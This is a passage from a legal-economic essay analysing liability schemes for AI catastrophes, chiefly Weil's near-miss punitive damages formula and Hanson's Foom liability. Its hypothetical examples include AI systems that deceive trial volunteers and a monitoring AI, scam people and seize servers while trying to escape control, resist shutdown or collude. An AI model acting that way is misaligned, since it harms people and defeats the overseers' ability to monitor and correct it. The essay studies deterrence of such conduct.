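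He is right about the difficulty, but negligence is a crude way to reward developers for benefits to other people. Excusing a careful developer from paying for $100 million of expected harm is worth $100 million to it, whether other people gain $80 million from the model or nothing. Weil calls this a poorly targeted subsidy. Negligence does better only if courts weigh the benefits of releasing the model against the risks and hold the developer liable when the risks are greater. The dispute about benefits therefore depends partly on whether courts are willing to call the release itself negligent.

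### Can releasing a model be negligent?

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil still argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, and that in such cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Economists would say the developer takes enough care but does too much of a dangerous activity. Their usual example is a driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. He drives carefully, so he is not negligent, but he exposes more pedestrians to danger for very little benefit.

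Ramakrishnan thinks this distinction matters less in court than in economics. A court can just as easily call it careless to release a model despite a serious remaining danger, and juries receive no instructions about activity levels. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which one judge said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk to others. He argues that although society accepts scenic drives, it does not accept the release of AI systems that nobody can control.

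These cases show that a court can find an activity negligent in itself, but not that it would do so for a frontier model. The Pennsylvania court was discussing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take, while a frontier model may be very useful to nearly all its users and dangerous mainly to other people. In *Bolton*, the woman hit by the cricket ball lost her case because the chance of such an injury was so small. A court might be less forgiving of a small chance of a catastrophe, but neither court had to decide that.

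Ramakrishnan also looked for lawsuits in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not control its model would invite punitive damages. That is probably true of a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself, since there are known ways to detect a user in distress. Negligence is harder to apply when a developer can honestly say that it took every known precaution and that none of them would have worked. The lawsuits over chatbots have not tested such a case.

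### When the developer could not pay

Negligence has a different advantage when the harm is larger than the developer's assets, because Shavell found that a developer can avoid liability entirely by taking care. Ramakrishnan applies this to a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that must choose between a 1% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a more profitable 1% risk of a $5 trillion one. Strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller catastrophe, since either would bankrupt it. Under negligence, it might choose the smaller one in the hope that a jury would find it had been careful.

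He gives a more detailed example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose one of three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost the developer under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected damages | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
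| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, since it costs $200 million and leaves $200 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme because it minimises the developer's own total cost. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care under a negligence rule, the developer would adopt it, because it would pay $50 million and owe no damages, which is $10 million less than the basic programme would cost it.

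Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak. If courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost the developer $200 million. It could instead choose the basic programme, accept that a court would find it negligent after a catastrophe, and expect to pay $60 million in all. The comprehensive programme would be worthwhile only if the developer had at least $30 billion in assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Courts would get more safety from this developer by requiring the advanced programme instead of the comprehensive one.

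Negligence therefore helps most with precautions that are known and fairly cheap compared with what the developer could lose. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can argue for such precautions by telling executives that following or exceeding best practice may save the company from bankruptcy. They can't say that under strict liability. But this argument works only if somebody knows what best practice is, and it gives the company little reason to search for precautions that no court yet expects.

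The comparison also assumes that the developer pays only after the catastrophe. If Weil's punitive damages for near misses worked as he intends, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay more for risking a $5 trillion catastrophe than for risking a $1 trillion one, and to pay while it still had the money.

### A malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be too hard for plaintiffs to prove. Lawsuits against AI developers require technical experts, and many of the best-qualified people used to work for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models. He proposes that a plaintiff who shows a model clearly malfunctioned should be able to take her case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for her but would not have to. In a stronger version, she would win unless the developer proved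 that it took reasonable care.

The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not usually happen without negligence. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated clear expectations about safety.

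If a model attacked the power grid on its own initiative, the widow could easily show a malfunction. Her claim is less certain if a criminal asked the model for help. A model that knowingly planned the attack with him acted like an accomplice, but one that answered what looked like an engineer's ordinary question about software did nothing that would be criminal if a person did it. She could therefore rely on the doctrine in some cases of misuse but would have to prove negligence in others.

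The main difference from strict liability is that the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan thinks this would preserve some of the incentive to take precautions against harms too large to pay for. He does not rule out strict products liability for the most egregious malfunctions, because he thinks such malfunctions are strong evidence that the developer either missed a precaution or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

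That inference is sound when a chatbot urges a child to kill himself and readily available monitoring would have caught it. It is weaker for the failures that most worry Weil. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliable, even careful developers will sometimes produce models that deceive people or break into computers, so a malfunction will not show which developers were careless. A jury could still decide that releasing such a model was unreasonable, but Weil expects courts to avoid judging the decision to release.

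## How could one lawsuit put a price on a catastrophe that did not happen?

American courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should instead ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If only one wrong in four leads to an award, the court should multiply damages by four, so that the wrongdoer also pays for the other three.

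*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) traces the idea of multiplying damages to Jeremy Bentham and illustrates it with a company that has a 1% chance of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, so the expected harm is $60,000. By changing its operations, the company could limit the damage to $5 million and the expected harm to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But if the company has only a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak, the change lowers its expected payment by just $2,500, from $15,000 to $12,500. Multiplying damages by four raises the saving to $10,000.

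If a company has only a 25% chance of having to pay for the harm it causes, its incentive to prevent that harm is equally weak whether it is careful or malicious. Calandrillo (2012) therefore argues that courts should award punitive damages whenever a wrongdoer might escape liability, even if the conduct was not egregious.

Craswell adds a complication that matters for AI. Suppose the change in operations also lowers the company's chance of having to pay from 25% to 10%, perhaps because it now looks more responsible in court. Without any multiplier, its expected payment falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and this $10,000 saving already equals the change's value to society. If the court multiplied every award by four, the company would save $40,000 by making the same change. The court could avoid this by matching the multiplier to each company's own chance of paying, using four for a company that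 left its operations alone and ten for one that changed them. A company's incentive to behave better depends on how much doing so lowers its expected payment, and that reduction can be small even when the payment is large.

### From missed lawsuits to impossible ones

In his AXRP interview, Weil says a polluter may escape liability because the victims don't know who poisoned them, or because suing would cost more than they could win. He extends the argument to an AI developer that escapes liability because nobody could collect the damages.

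A court that hears one toxic-leak case in four can charge for the other three because they are the same kind of event. This multiplier can't be applied directly to human extinction, because no court will ever hear an extinction case and so there is no award to multiply. Weil would instead have courts charge for the risk of catastrophe in a near-miss case, and calls this pulling the expected liability forward.

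He describes a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion harm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that comes to $1 billion. Extinction would kill eight billion people, an $80 quadrillion harm, and a 1 in a million chance of that comes to $80 billion, not counting people not yet born. On these figures, the developer should expect to pay $81 billion for the two risks.

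In the version of the drug-trial example in Weil's "centerpiece" essay, the AI system that deceives the volunteers also deceives a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The first system may have revealed that it would deceive people over something so small because it had narrow goals, a short time horizon or a poor understanding of its own situation. Weil accepts that if the developer could show it had good reason beforehand to be confident that the system had such limitations, the developer may not have risked anything much worse. He doubts that most developers could show this.

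Another of his examples of a near miss is an AI system's failed attempt to take power. The system scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before somebody shuts it down. The people it cheated can sue.

In Weil's hypothetical drug trial, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, it would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

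The jury would have to judge the risk as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the system. By the time of the lawsuit, everyone knows that the catastrophe did not happen, and the company has probably withdrawn the system, so the remaining danger may be close to zero. Weil wants the developer to pay for the larger risk it took earlier. The deception may help to show what the developer should have known, but the jury should not assume the developer could have foreseen it with certainty. Estimating such a risk is the hardest part of the scheme. Whether the Constitution permits an award 200 times the compensation is a separate problem.

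### The formula

Dividing $2 billion equally among the participants makes sense because they all suffered the same injury in the same way. For plaintiffs with different injuries, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $15 million |
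| N | Expected harm from the uninsurable risks the developer took | $100 million |
| CP | The plaintiff's compensatory damages | $2 million |
| CT | Total expected harm that courts could compensate | $20 million |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | 0.6 |
| EA | Average elasticity across all the compensable harms | 0.4 |

The plaintiff in the example suffered $2 million of an expected $20 million in compensable harm. That is a tenth, so she would receive $10 million of the $100 million if all injuries counted equally. The last part of the formula, 0.6 divided by 0.4, raises this by half, to $15 million.

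An elasticity measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against a particular kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Suppose half of the $20 million in expected harm comes from the model deceiving people and the other half from mistakes in invoices. Halving the deception would reduce the uninsurable risk by 30%, which makes its elasticity 0.6. Halving the invoice mistakes would reduce the risk by 10%, so their elasticity is 0.2, and the average is 0.4. Someone who lost $2 million through deception would receive $15 million in punitive damages, and a business that lost $2 million through bad invoices would receive $5 million. Deception accounts for $75 million of the expected punitive damages and invoices for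 $25 million, which together make N. (They add up only if the average gives more weight to larger harms. With two harms of equal size, the weighting makes no difference.)

Weil includes elasticity because a developer will look for the cheapest way to lower its punitive damages. If juries use the figures in the example whatever precautions the developer takes, it can save money only by preventing lawsuits. Halving the deception would save $37.5 million, three times the $12.5 million saved by halving the invoice mistakes, and would also reduce the uninsurable risk by three times as much. Without the elasticities, either precaution would save $25 million, and the developer might fix only the invoice mistakes because they are easier to fix.

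In the comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that developers might prevent the warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe, so he thinks the formula must give elasticity a lot of weight.

### Expected harm or actual harm?

Weil wants the developer to expect to pay N, the full cost of the uninsurable risk. Its expected payment depends on the figure courts use for CT, the total compensable harm. Suppose the $20 million of expected harm in the example comes from a 10% chance of a single incident that would do $200 million of harm. After the incident, a court could divide by either the expected $20 million or the actual $200 million.

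| | Dividing by expected harm | Dividing by actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Compensable harm used for CT | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive damages if the incident happens | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Chance of the incident | 10% | 10% |
| Developer's expected punitive damages | $100 million | $10 million |

Nine times out of ten, the developer pays nothing because no incident occurs. To make up for this, the total award has to be ten times N, just as Polinsky and Shavell multiply by four when only one wrong in four leads to an award. A court that divides by the actual harm leaves out this multiplier, so the developer pays, on average, for a tenth of the risk. If the developer also had an even chance of not being sued over the incident, the court would have to double the $1 billion.

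Weil's post defines CT as expected harm, but suggests that a jury could find the figure by estimating how much compensable harm the system has "actually done". Weil reasons that the company will probably withdraw a system that has revealed its misalignment, and that courts can deal with any modified version separately. A jury may be able to conclude from this that the harm is complete, but not how likely it was to happen.

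His figures for the drug trial have the same problem. He divides $2 billion among the people who were hurt, so the developer's expected payment is $2 billion only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of a near miss was 10%, the expected payment would be $200 million. Charging for the whole risk would require a total award of $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant.

The choice makes little difference for small, frequent harms. If a model makes mistakes in a million invoices, the actual harm will roughly match the expected harm. The choice makes a large difference for rare incidents, and the near misses that reveal the most about a catastrophe may well be rare.

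Dividing by the actual harm also rewards the developer for hiding the problem. Suppose the developer can make the $200 million incident half as likely without making a catastrophe any less likely, perhaps by training the model to avoid only the kind of deception that victims tend to notice. The chance of an incident falls to 5%, while N stays at $100 million. If the court divides by actual harm, the expected punitive damages fall from $10 million to $5 million. Halving the risk of catastrophe instead would save the developer the same amount, so it would choose whichever was cheaper.

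If the court divides by expected harm, CT falls from $20 million to $10 million and the total award for an incident rises from $1 billion to $2 billion. The expected punitive damages stay at $100 million, so the developer saves nothing on them by hiding the problem, but halving the risk of catastrophe would save it $50 million. This works because, as with Craswell's multiplier of ten, the award rises as the chance of paying it falls. Weil says measures that reduce compensable harm without reducing N would not lower a developer's expected punitive damages. That is true only if courts divide by expected harm, and even then he notes an exception for a developer that eliminates compensable harm altogether, because nobody could then sue it.

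Using expected harm also lets a jury work out one plaintiff's share without knowing how many other people will sue. A jury that uses actual harm has to know the total, and if it hears the case before most victims have come forward, it may give the early plaintiffs too much.

But expected harm is harder to determine. The jury would need to estimate how likely both the near miss and the catastrophe were. It would also have to accept that a developer whose incidents are rarer should pay more for each one, even if the injuries are identical. In Craswell's example, the company that improves its operations pays $50 million when it is caught, compared with $24 million for the company that does not. He recognises that this may offend people's sense of justice.

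### The trillion-dollar example again

The developer in the earlier example turned down a $300 million precaution that would have halved its model's 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It did so because the precaution would have saved it and its insurer only $55 million.

Now suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, with or without the precaution, and that courts apply Weil's formula using expected harm. N is $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. Total punitive damages for a near miss would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would expect to pay $1 billion or $500 million, respectively. The precaution now saves the developer $500 million in expected damages, so the developer takes it.

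The formula would also correct the other two mistakes in that example. Keeping the ability to shut down every copy of the model, which gained the developer nothing before, would now lower N by $800 million. And the developer would no longer release a model worth $400 million to it, because it would expect to pay more than that in punitive damages. (The scheme slightly overcharges, because the developer would still lose everything in an actual catastrophe. That adds about $110 million to its expected costs.)

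If courts divided by the actual harm instead, total punitive damages for a near miss would be only $1 billion, or $500 million with the precaution. The precaution would save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages, on top of the original $55 million. The developer would still refuse to spend $300 million.

Researchers sometimes speak of an "alignment tax", the extra money and time needed to build a system that does what its makers intend. On AXRP, Weil calls liability a "misalignment tax", which he hopes will be larger than the alignment tax. It could be larger under the expected-harm version of the formula, but under the other version it might be too small to change what the developer does.

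A developer also has to be able to pay the punitive damages. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10, charging for the full $1 billion of risk would require an award of $200 billion. The developer and its insurer have $110 billion, so the developer would be judgment-proof for the near miss as well as the catastrophe. On these figures, punitive damages can cover the whole risk only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

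Weil writes in his Noema essay that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With a $10 billion policy, the limit is $10 trillion, enough for his example of a million deaths. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion.

The expected cost of extinction is much harder to cover. The developer with an $81 billion expected bill could cover it from $110 billion only if its system had at least about a 74% chance of causing a near miss. It is difficult to imagine a developer knowingly releasing such a system, and one that did would face many other risks.

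Weil said on the AXRP podcast that the scheme can work without many near misses, as long as each system is likely to cause one before it causes a catastrophe and developers expect this. If the threat of liability worked perfectly, developers would be so careful that no one would ever pay damages. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that ten cases would be much better than one, because different juries' errors would tend to average out and some victims might never sue. Weil agreed that a few would help.

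### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested charging extra for near misses, in a blog post called *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system assigned to improve itself makes a huge secret advance and rapidly becomes far more capable. Its values change as it improves, its owners do not notice or do not act, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was high and do little harm if it was low.

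He reasons that so specific a disaster should have many near misses. The AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, for example, or escape its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage. Like Weil, he proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, but he calculates the damages differently:

D = (M + H) × F^k

D is the total the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. The exponent k, which Hanson writes as N, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

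- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Hanson leaves the values of M and F open to debate. Suppose M is $10 million and F is 5. In Weil's drug trial, the participants suffered $10 million of harm, and the system probably met three conditions because it was intentionally deceptive, was an agent, and could do a wide range of tasks. M plus the harm is $20 million, and multiplying that by 5 three times means the developer owes $2.5 billion. This is close to the $2 billion in punitive damages that Weil's figures produce, but only because F is 5. If F were 2, the developer would owe $160 million.

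The result is also very sensitive to each condition. The system in the trial fooled the AI monitor, so a plaintiff might argue that the owner's monitoring was negligent. If the jury agreed, the damages would rise fivefold, from $2.5 billion to $12.5 billion. That increase would depend on a finding of fault, even though the scheme uses strict liability because proper care is hard to judge.

Hanson's fixed amount, M, covers a case that Weil's formula handles badly. Suppose a system tries to break free of its owners and steals $1,000 from someone before the owners stop it. If the incident meets four of Hanson's conditions, the developer would owe about $6.25 billion with the same M and F. Under Weil's formula, the victim's punitive damages depend on her compensatory damages. If N, CT and the elasticities were the same as in the table of symbols, she would receive $7,500. Weil's scheme could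 still charge for the whole risk on average, because other incidents would do more harm and lead to larger awards. But in this case the developer would pay very little for a frightening failure, and the victim would have little reason to sue.

Someone who lost $1,000 should not receive most of Hanson's $6.25 billion. In June 2024, Hanson added that he wanted a large part of such awards to go to a much broader group than the victims. Weil similarly proposes putting a share of punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Craswell points out that, for fines and damages in general, who receives the money usually makes little difference to deterrence.

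Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said he could see the proposal helping if countries enforced it worldwide. In a LessWrong reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, the writer at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, but on reflection preferred it to any likely pause or ban. The writer suggested making the most ambitious AI companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

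Hanson told Weil that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would do so by much. He told AXRP that the formula struck him as fairly arbitrary, that it gives every condition equal weight, and that many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide how to treat a system that was only partly self-improving. Weil's own formula is at least meant to measure the right quantity, the expected harm from the risk the developer took, but he admits that several of its terms are very hard to estimate.

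Filan asked whether someone could spend a year devising a simpler rule that approximated Weil's formula and left juries with less to decide. Weil thought this would be very valuable. He thought judges would be unlikely to impose such a rule, but an expert witness could present it to a jury, and a legislature could require juries by statute to follow it. He did not think anyone yet had the technical knowledge to produce one.

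## Could courts lawfully award such damages, and could juries calculate them?

In Weil's example of a clinical drug trial, 100 participants suffer $10 million of harm, and the jury adds $2 billion in punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. An American judge would almost certainly overturn that award today. State law normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and even if a state dropped that requirement, the US Constitution would still limit the award.

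### What a state could change

Recklessness is much worse than ordinary carelessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs could seldom prove it in cases of AI harm.

Where judges created the requirement, a state's highest court can drop it, but California and some other states put it in a statute, so their courts cannot simply abandon it. Weil thinks courts should drop the requirement but told AXRP that they probably won't. He noted that Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called much more prestigious than himself, made the economic case for doing so in 1998. He suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, which seems out of place if a company did nothing wrong. He still wants plaintiffs to ask courts to drop the requirement, because it would be valuable if one state agreed, and trying would show legislatures what they need to change.

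A court would also have to accept a new reason for awarding punitive damages. Trout calls Weil's use of them unprecedented and objects that it would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil's closest analogy comes from criminal law, where an attacker who tries to kill his victim gets a longer sentence than one who only meant to beat him up. The analogy shows that the law sometimes punishes people for harm that did not happen. But the attacker gets the longer sentence because he meant to kill, so the analogy also supports the malice requirement that Weil wants to remove.

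A legislature could confine the change to AI. A court would find that harder to justify. But Weil expects little effect outside AI, because regulation already displaces tort claims in many other fields with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power.

Some states also cap punitive damages by statute. A cap of three times compensation would reduce the award in the drug trial from $2 billion to $30 million. Courts generally have to apply such a cap, so the legislature would need to lift it for AI cases. Weil says that statutes reforming tort law almost always limit liability, so lifting a cap would be unusual.

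### The Supreme Court's limits

The due process clause forbids a state to take property without due process of law. In *BMW of North America v. Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) used it to overturn a $2 million award to a man whose new BMW had been repainted before he bought it. His actual loss was $4,000. The Court said that a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, and told judges to consider three things:

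- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was
- how the award compares with the harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff
- how the award compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct

The ratio became more important in the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal car crash. His insurer refused to settle for his $50,000 policy limit, lost at trial, and told Campbell and his wife to put their house up for sale to pay the rest. The insurer eventually paid, but the couple sued it and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive, saying that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process and that where compensation is substantial, the limit might be as low as one to one.

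The ratio in the drug trial is 200 to one. At nine to one, the participants would share $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion, and at one to one they would share $10 million.

Some awards under Weil's formula would be smaller. For an average injury, the ratio equals the expected uninsurable harm (N) divided by the expected compensable harm. In the example that accompanied the formula, N was five times the compensable harm, and a plaintiff who lost $2 million received $15 million, a ratio of 7.5 to one, which might be lawful. But Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, and the larger that share is, the further his awards will exceed nine to one.

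The Utah Supreme Court had defended the $145 million partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. This is Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning for multiplying damages. Taken literally, it would have justified $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the actual harm. Polinsky had joined a brief asking the Court to overturn the award.

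The Court left room for higher ratios when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss, and it had suggested earlier, in *BMW*, that they might be necessary when an injury is hard to detect. Someone who lost $1,000 to an AI system trying to escape its owners might benefit from this exception. The drug-trial participants have a weaker claim to it, because a court might well consider $100,000 each substantial.

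Reprehensibility is a problem for Weil's proposal even if a state abolishes its malice requirement. Under *State Farm*, courts should award punitive damages only if the defendant's culpability is "so reprehensible" that compensation is not enough. A strictly liable developer may have taken every known precaution. The physical injuries in the drug trial would count against the developer, but a court would have to decide whether to treat the AI system's deceit as the developer's own. Weil accepts that the Supreme Court would need to approve punitive damages without malice or recklessness, an obstacle he calls "not totally insuperable".

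### Whose potential harm?

The best precedent for awarding damages for harm that did not occur is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO was liable for slander of title, or falsely casting doubt on someone's ownership of property. The actual damages were $19,000 and the punitive damages were $10 million, a ratio of 526 to one. The Court upheld the award, and the leading opinion compared it with the harm that TXO's conduct could have caused. But only three of the nine justices fully supported that opinion. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, relied instead on TXO's malice.

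The U.S. Supreme Court made this precedent much less useful to Weil in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other smokers in Oregon had died. The Court ruled 5–4 that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It also said that "potential harm" means potential harm to the plaintiff.

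This would exclude nearly all of N. The $2 billion of expected harm in the drug trial is spread over everyone the catastrophe might have hurt. If those people were the 340 million residents of the United States, each participant's share would be about $6.

A participant could argue that the court should not discount the harm by its probability. If her life is worth $10 million, a $20 million award is only twice the harm she would have suffered had the catastrophe killed her. But if the catastrophe would have killed 100,000 Americans, her chance of dying in it was about 1 in 1.7 million. TXO was trying to take property from its victims, and a court might decline to extend that precedent to a plaintiff who was so unlikely to be harmed.

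Weil's scheme avoids some of the problems that troubled the Court in *Philip Morris*. Philip Morris could not question absent smokers about whether they had known that cigarettes were dangerous, but an AI developer could use its own experts to dispute the risk of catastrophe. The absent smokers might also have sued for their own injuries and made the company pay twice, whereas nobody can sue over a catastrophe that did not happen, and Weil's formula divides N among the near-miss plaintiffs.

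The Court also allows a jury to consider danger to the public when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, so a jury could award more because the developer endangered millions of people. But it could not add up the expected harm to those people and charge the developer for the total, which is what Weil's formula requires. An award based on a vague sense of outrage might therefore be easier to defend than one the jury calculated.

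### What a statute could change

Weil suggests that a statute might solve much of the due process problem by giving developers fair notice. A legislature could also set large civil penalties for the same conduct, which would make a large punitive award look less excessive. Neither step would let a jury punish a developer for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

A state statute has a further weakness, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *BMW* that a state's penalties must rest on its interest in protecting its own consumers and economy. About 1 in 200 people live in California, so a California court that counted only the danger to Californians would ignore nearly all the expected harm from human extinction. The problem is smaller if the developer trained the model in California, because a state has more authority over what a company does within its borders. A federal statute would avoid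 the problem, since Congress can make policy for the whole country.

| Obstacle | Could a state court remove it? | Could a state legislature? | Could Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice or recklessness under state law | Yes, unless a statute requires it | Yes | Yes |
| No precedent for charging for this kind of risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State cap on punitive damages | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
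| Limits on one state's power over conduct elsewhere | No | No | Yes |
| Lack of fair notice | Only for later cases | Probably | Probably |
| Constitutional limits on the ratio | No | Perhaps in part | Perhaps in part |
| No punishment for harm to people outside the lawsuit | No | No | No |

Only the Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment, could remove the last obstacle.

### Estimating N

If the law allowed a jury to charge for the whole risk, Weil would have experts estimate N from model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The experts would list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. Multiplying these two chances by the harm gives the expected harm. The figures below are invented to match the $2 billion in the drug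 trial.

| Possible catastrophe | Chance the system is capable | Chance it happens if so | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs a biological weapon | 10% | 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Sabotages power grids | 20% | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

Weil treats the total as a lower bound on N because it leaves out any catastrophe the experts did not consider. He would also look at more general warning signs, such as whether the system seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems.

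It is easier to test whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen than whether it ever would. If a system behaves well in 600 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 200 similar situations. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such tests. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests, and the system in the drug trial had already deceived the AI system monitoring it.

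N is the risk as it stood at training or deployment, so Weil says experts may use the incident to help decide which catastrophes to study, but should not treat it as a reason to assign them higher probabilities. This weakens one of his arguments for liability, that a jury is better informed than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. His rule prevents the jury from using much of that information.

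Current law also undervalues deaths. In almost every state, damages for a death cover what relatives lost but not the value of the life to the person who died. Weil notes that if everyone died quickly and painlessly, damages under this rule would be zero, because no relatives would survive. He doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his scheme would apply the rule so literally. But the rule could also make N too low for smaller catastrophes, and he wants state legislatures to change it.

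### When the experts disagree

At trial, each side would call experts. Suppose the plaintiffs' expert says the system had a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the developer's says 0.02%. Both might be honest, since informed people disagree at least this much about AI risk. Weil told AXRP that he expects juries to choose between such experts as they do in other technical cases. The table shows the awards in the drug trial if the jury accepts either expert's figure or Weil's 0.2%.

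| Chance of catastrophe | N | Punitive damages per participant | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million | 20 to 1 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 to 1 |

A tenfold error in N causes a tenfold error in the award. Averaging the two experts' figures for N does not help much, because the average is $10.1 billion, five times the correct amount if the true chance was 0.2%.

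Trout objects that courts' estimates of how closely a near miss is correlated with the larger risk would be improvised and erratic and would not use all the available information. The same objection applies to estimates of N. Weil replies that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are not biased in one direction. Developers decide how careful to be before they know which jury they will face, so their decision depends on the award they expect on average.

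This is correct in principle, but the dollar amounts of the errors have to cancel out. If half of all juries believed each expert, the average N would again be $10.1 billion. To bring the average down to $2 billion, ten juries would have to believe the developer's expert for every one that believed the plaintiffs'.

Even if they did, the developer could not always pay the larger awards. Suppose the near miss had only a 10% chance of happening, so the court multiplies each award by ten to cover the whole risk. The awards become $2 billion or $200 billion, and the average is still correct, at $20 billion. But the developer in the earlier example could pay only $110 billion, including its insurance, so plaintiffs would collect about $11.8 billion on average. More erratic juries therefore reduce the amount a developer with limited assets expects to pay. The Supreme Court's ratio limits also lower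 the average award, because they reduce the highest awards without raising the lowest.

### Do regulators have the same problem?

Weil also replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of how large that risk is. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to make that estimate too, and earlier than a jury would.

The regulator does not need such an accurate number, though. If a $300 million precaution would halve the risk, it is worth requiring whenever N is more than $600 million, so a regulator would make the same decision whether it thought N was $2 billion or $20 billion. The difference matters for liability. If N is really $2 billion, halving the risk is worth $1 billion, but a developer that expects to be charged for $20 billion would be willing to spend up to $10 billion to do it. It might also withhold a model that ought to be released.

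A regulator, by contrast, has to know that the precaution works. Weil thinks this is the harder problem, and for the most capable systems he is probably right. Even a badly measured charge gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody has found yet.

### Safety or lawyers

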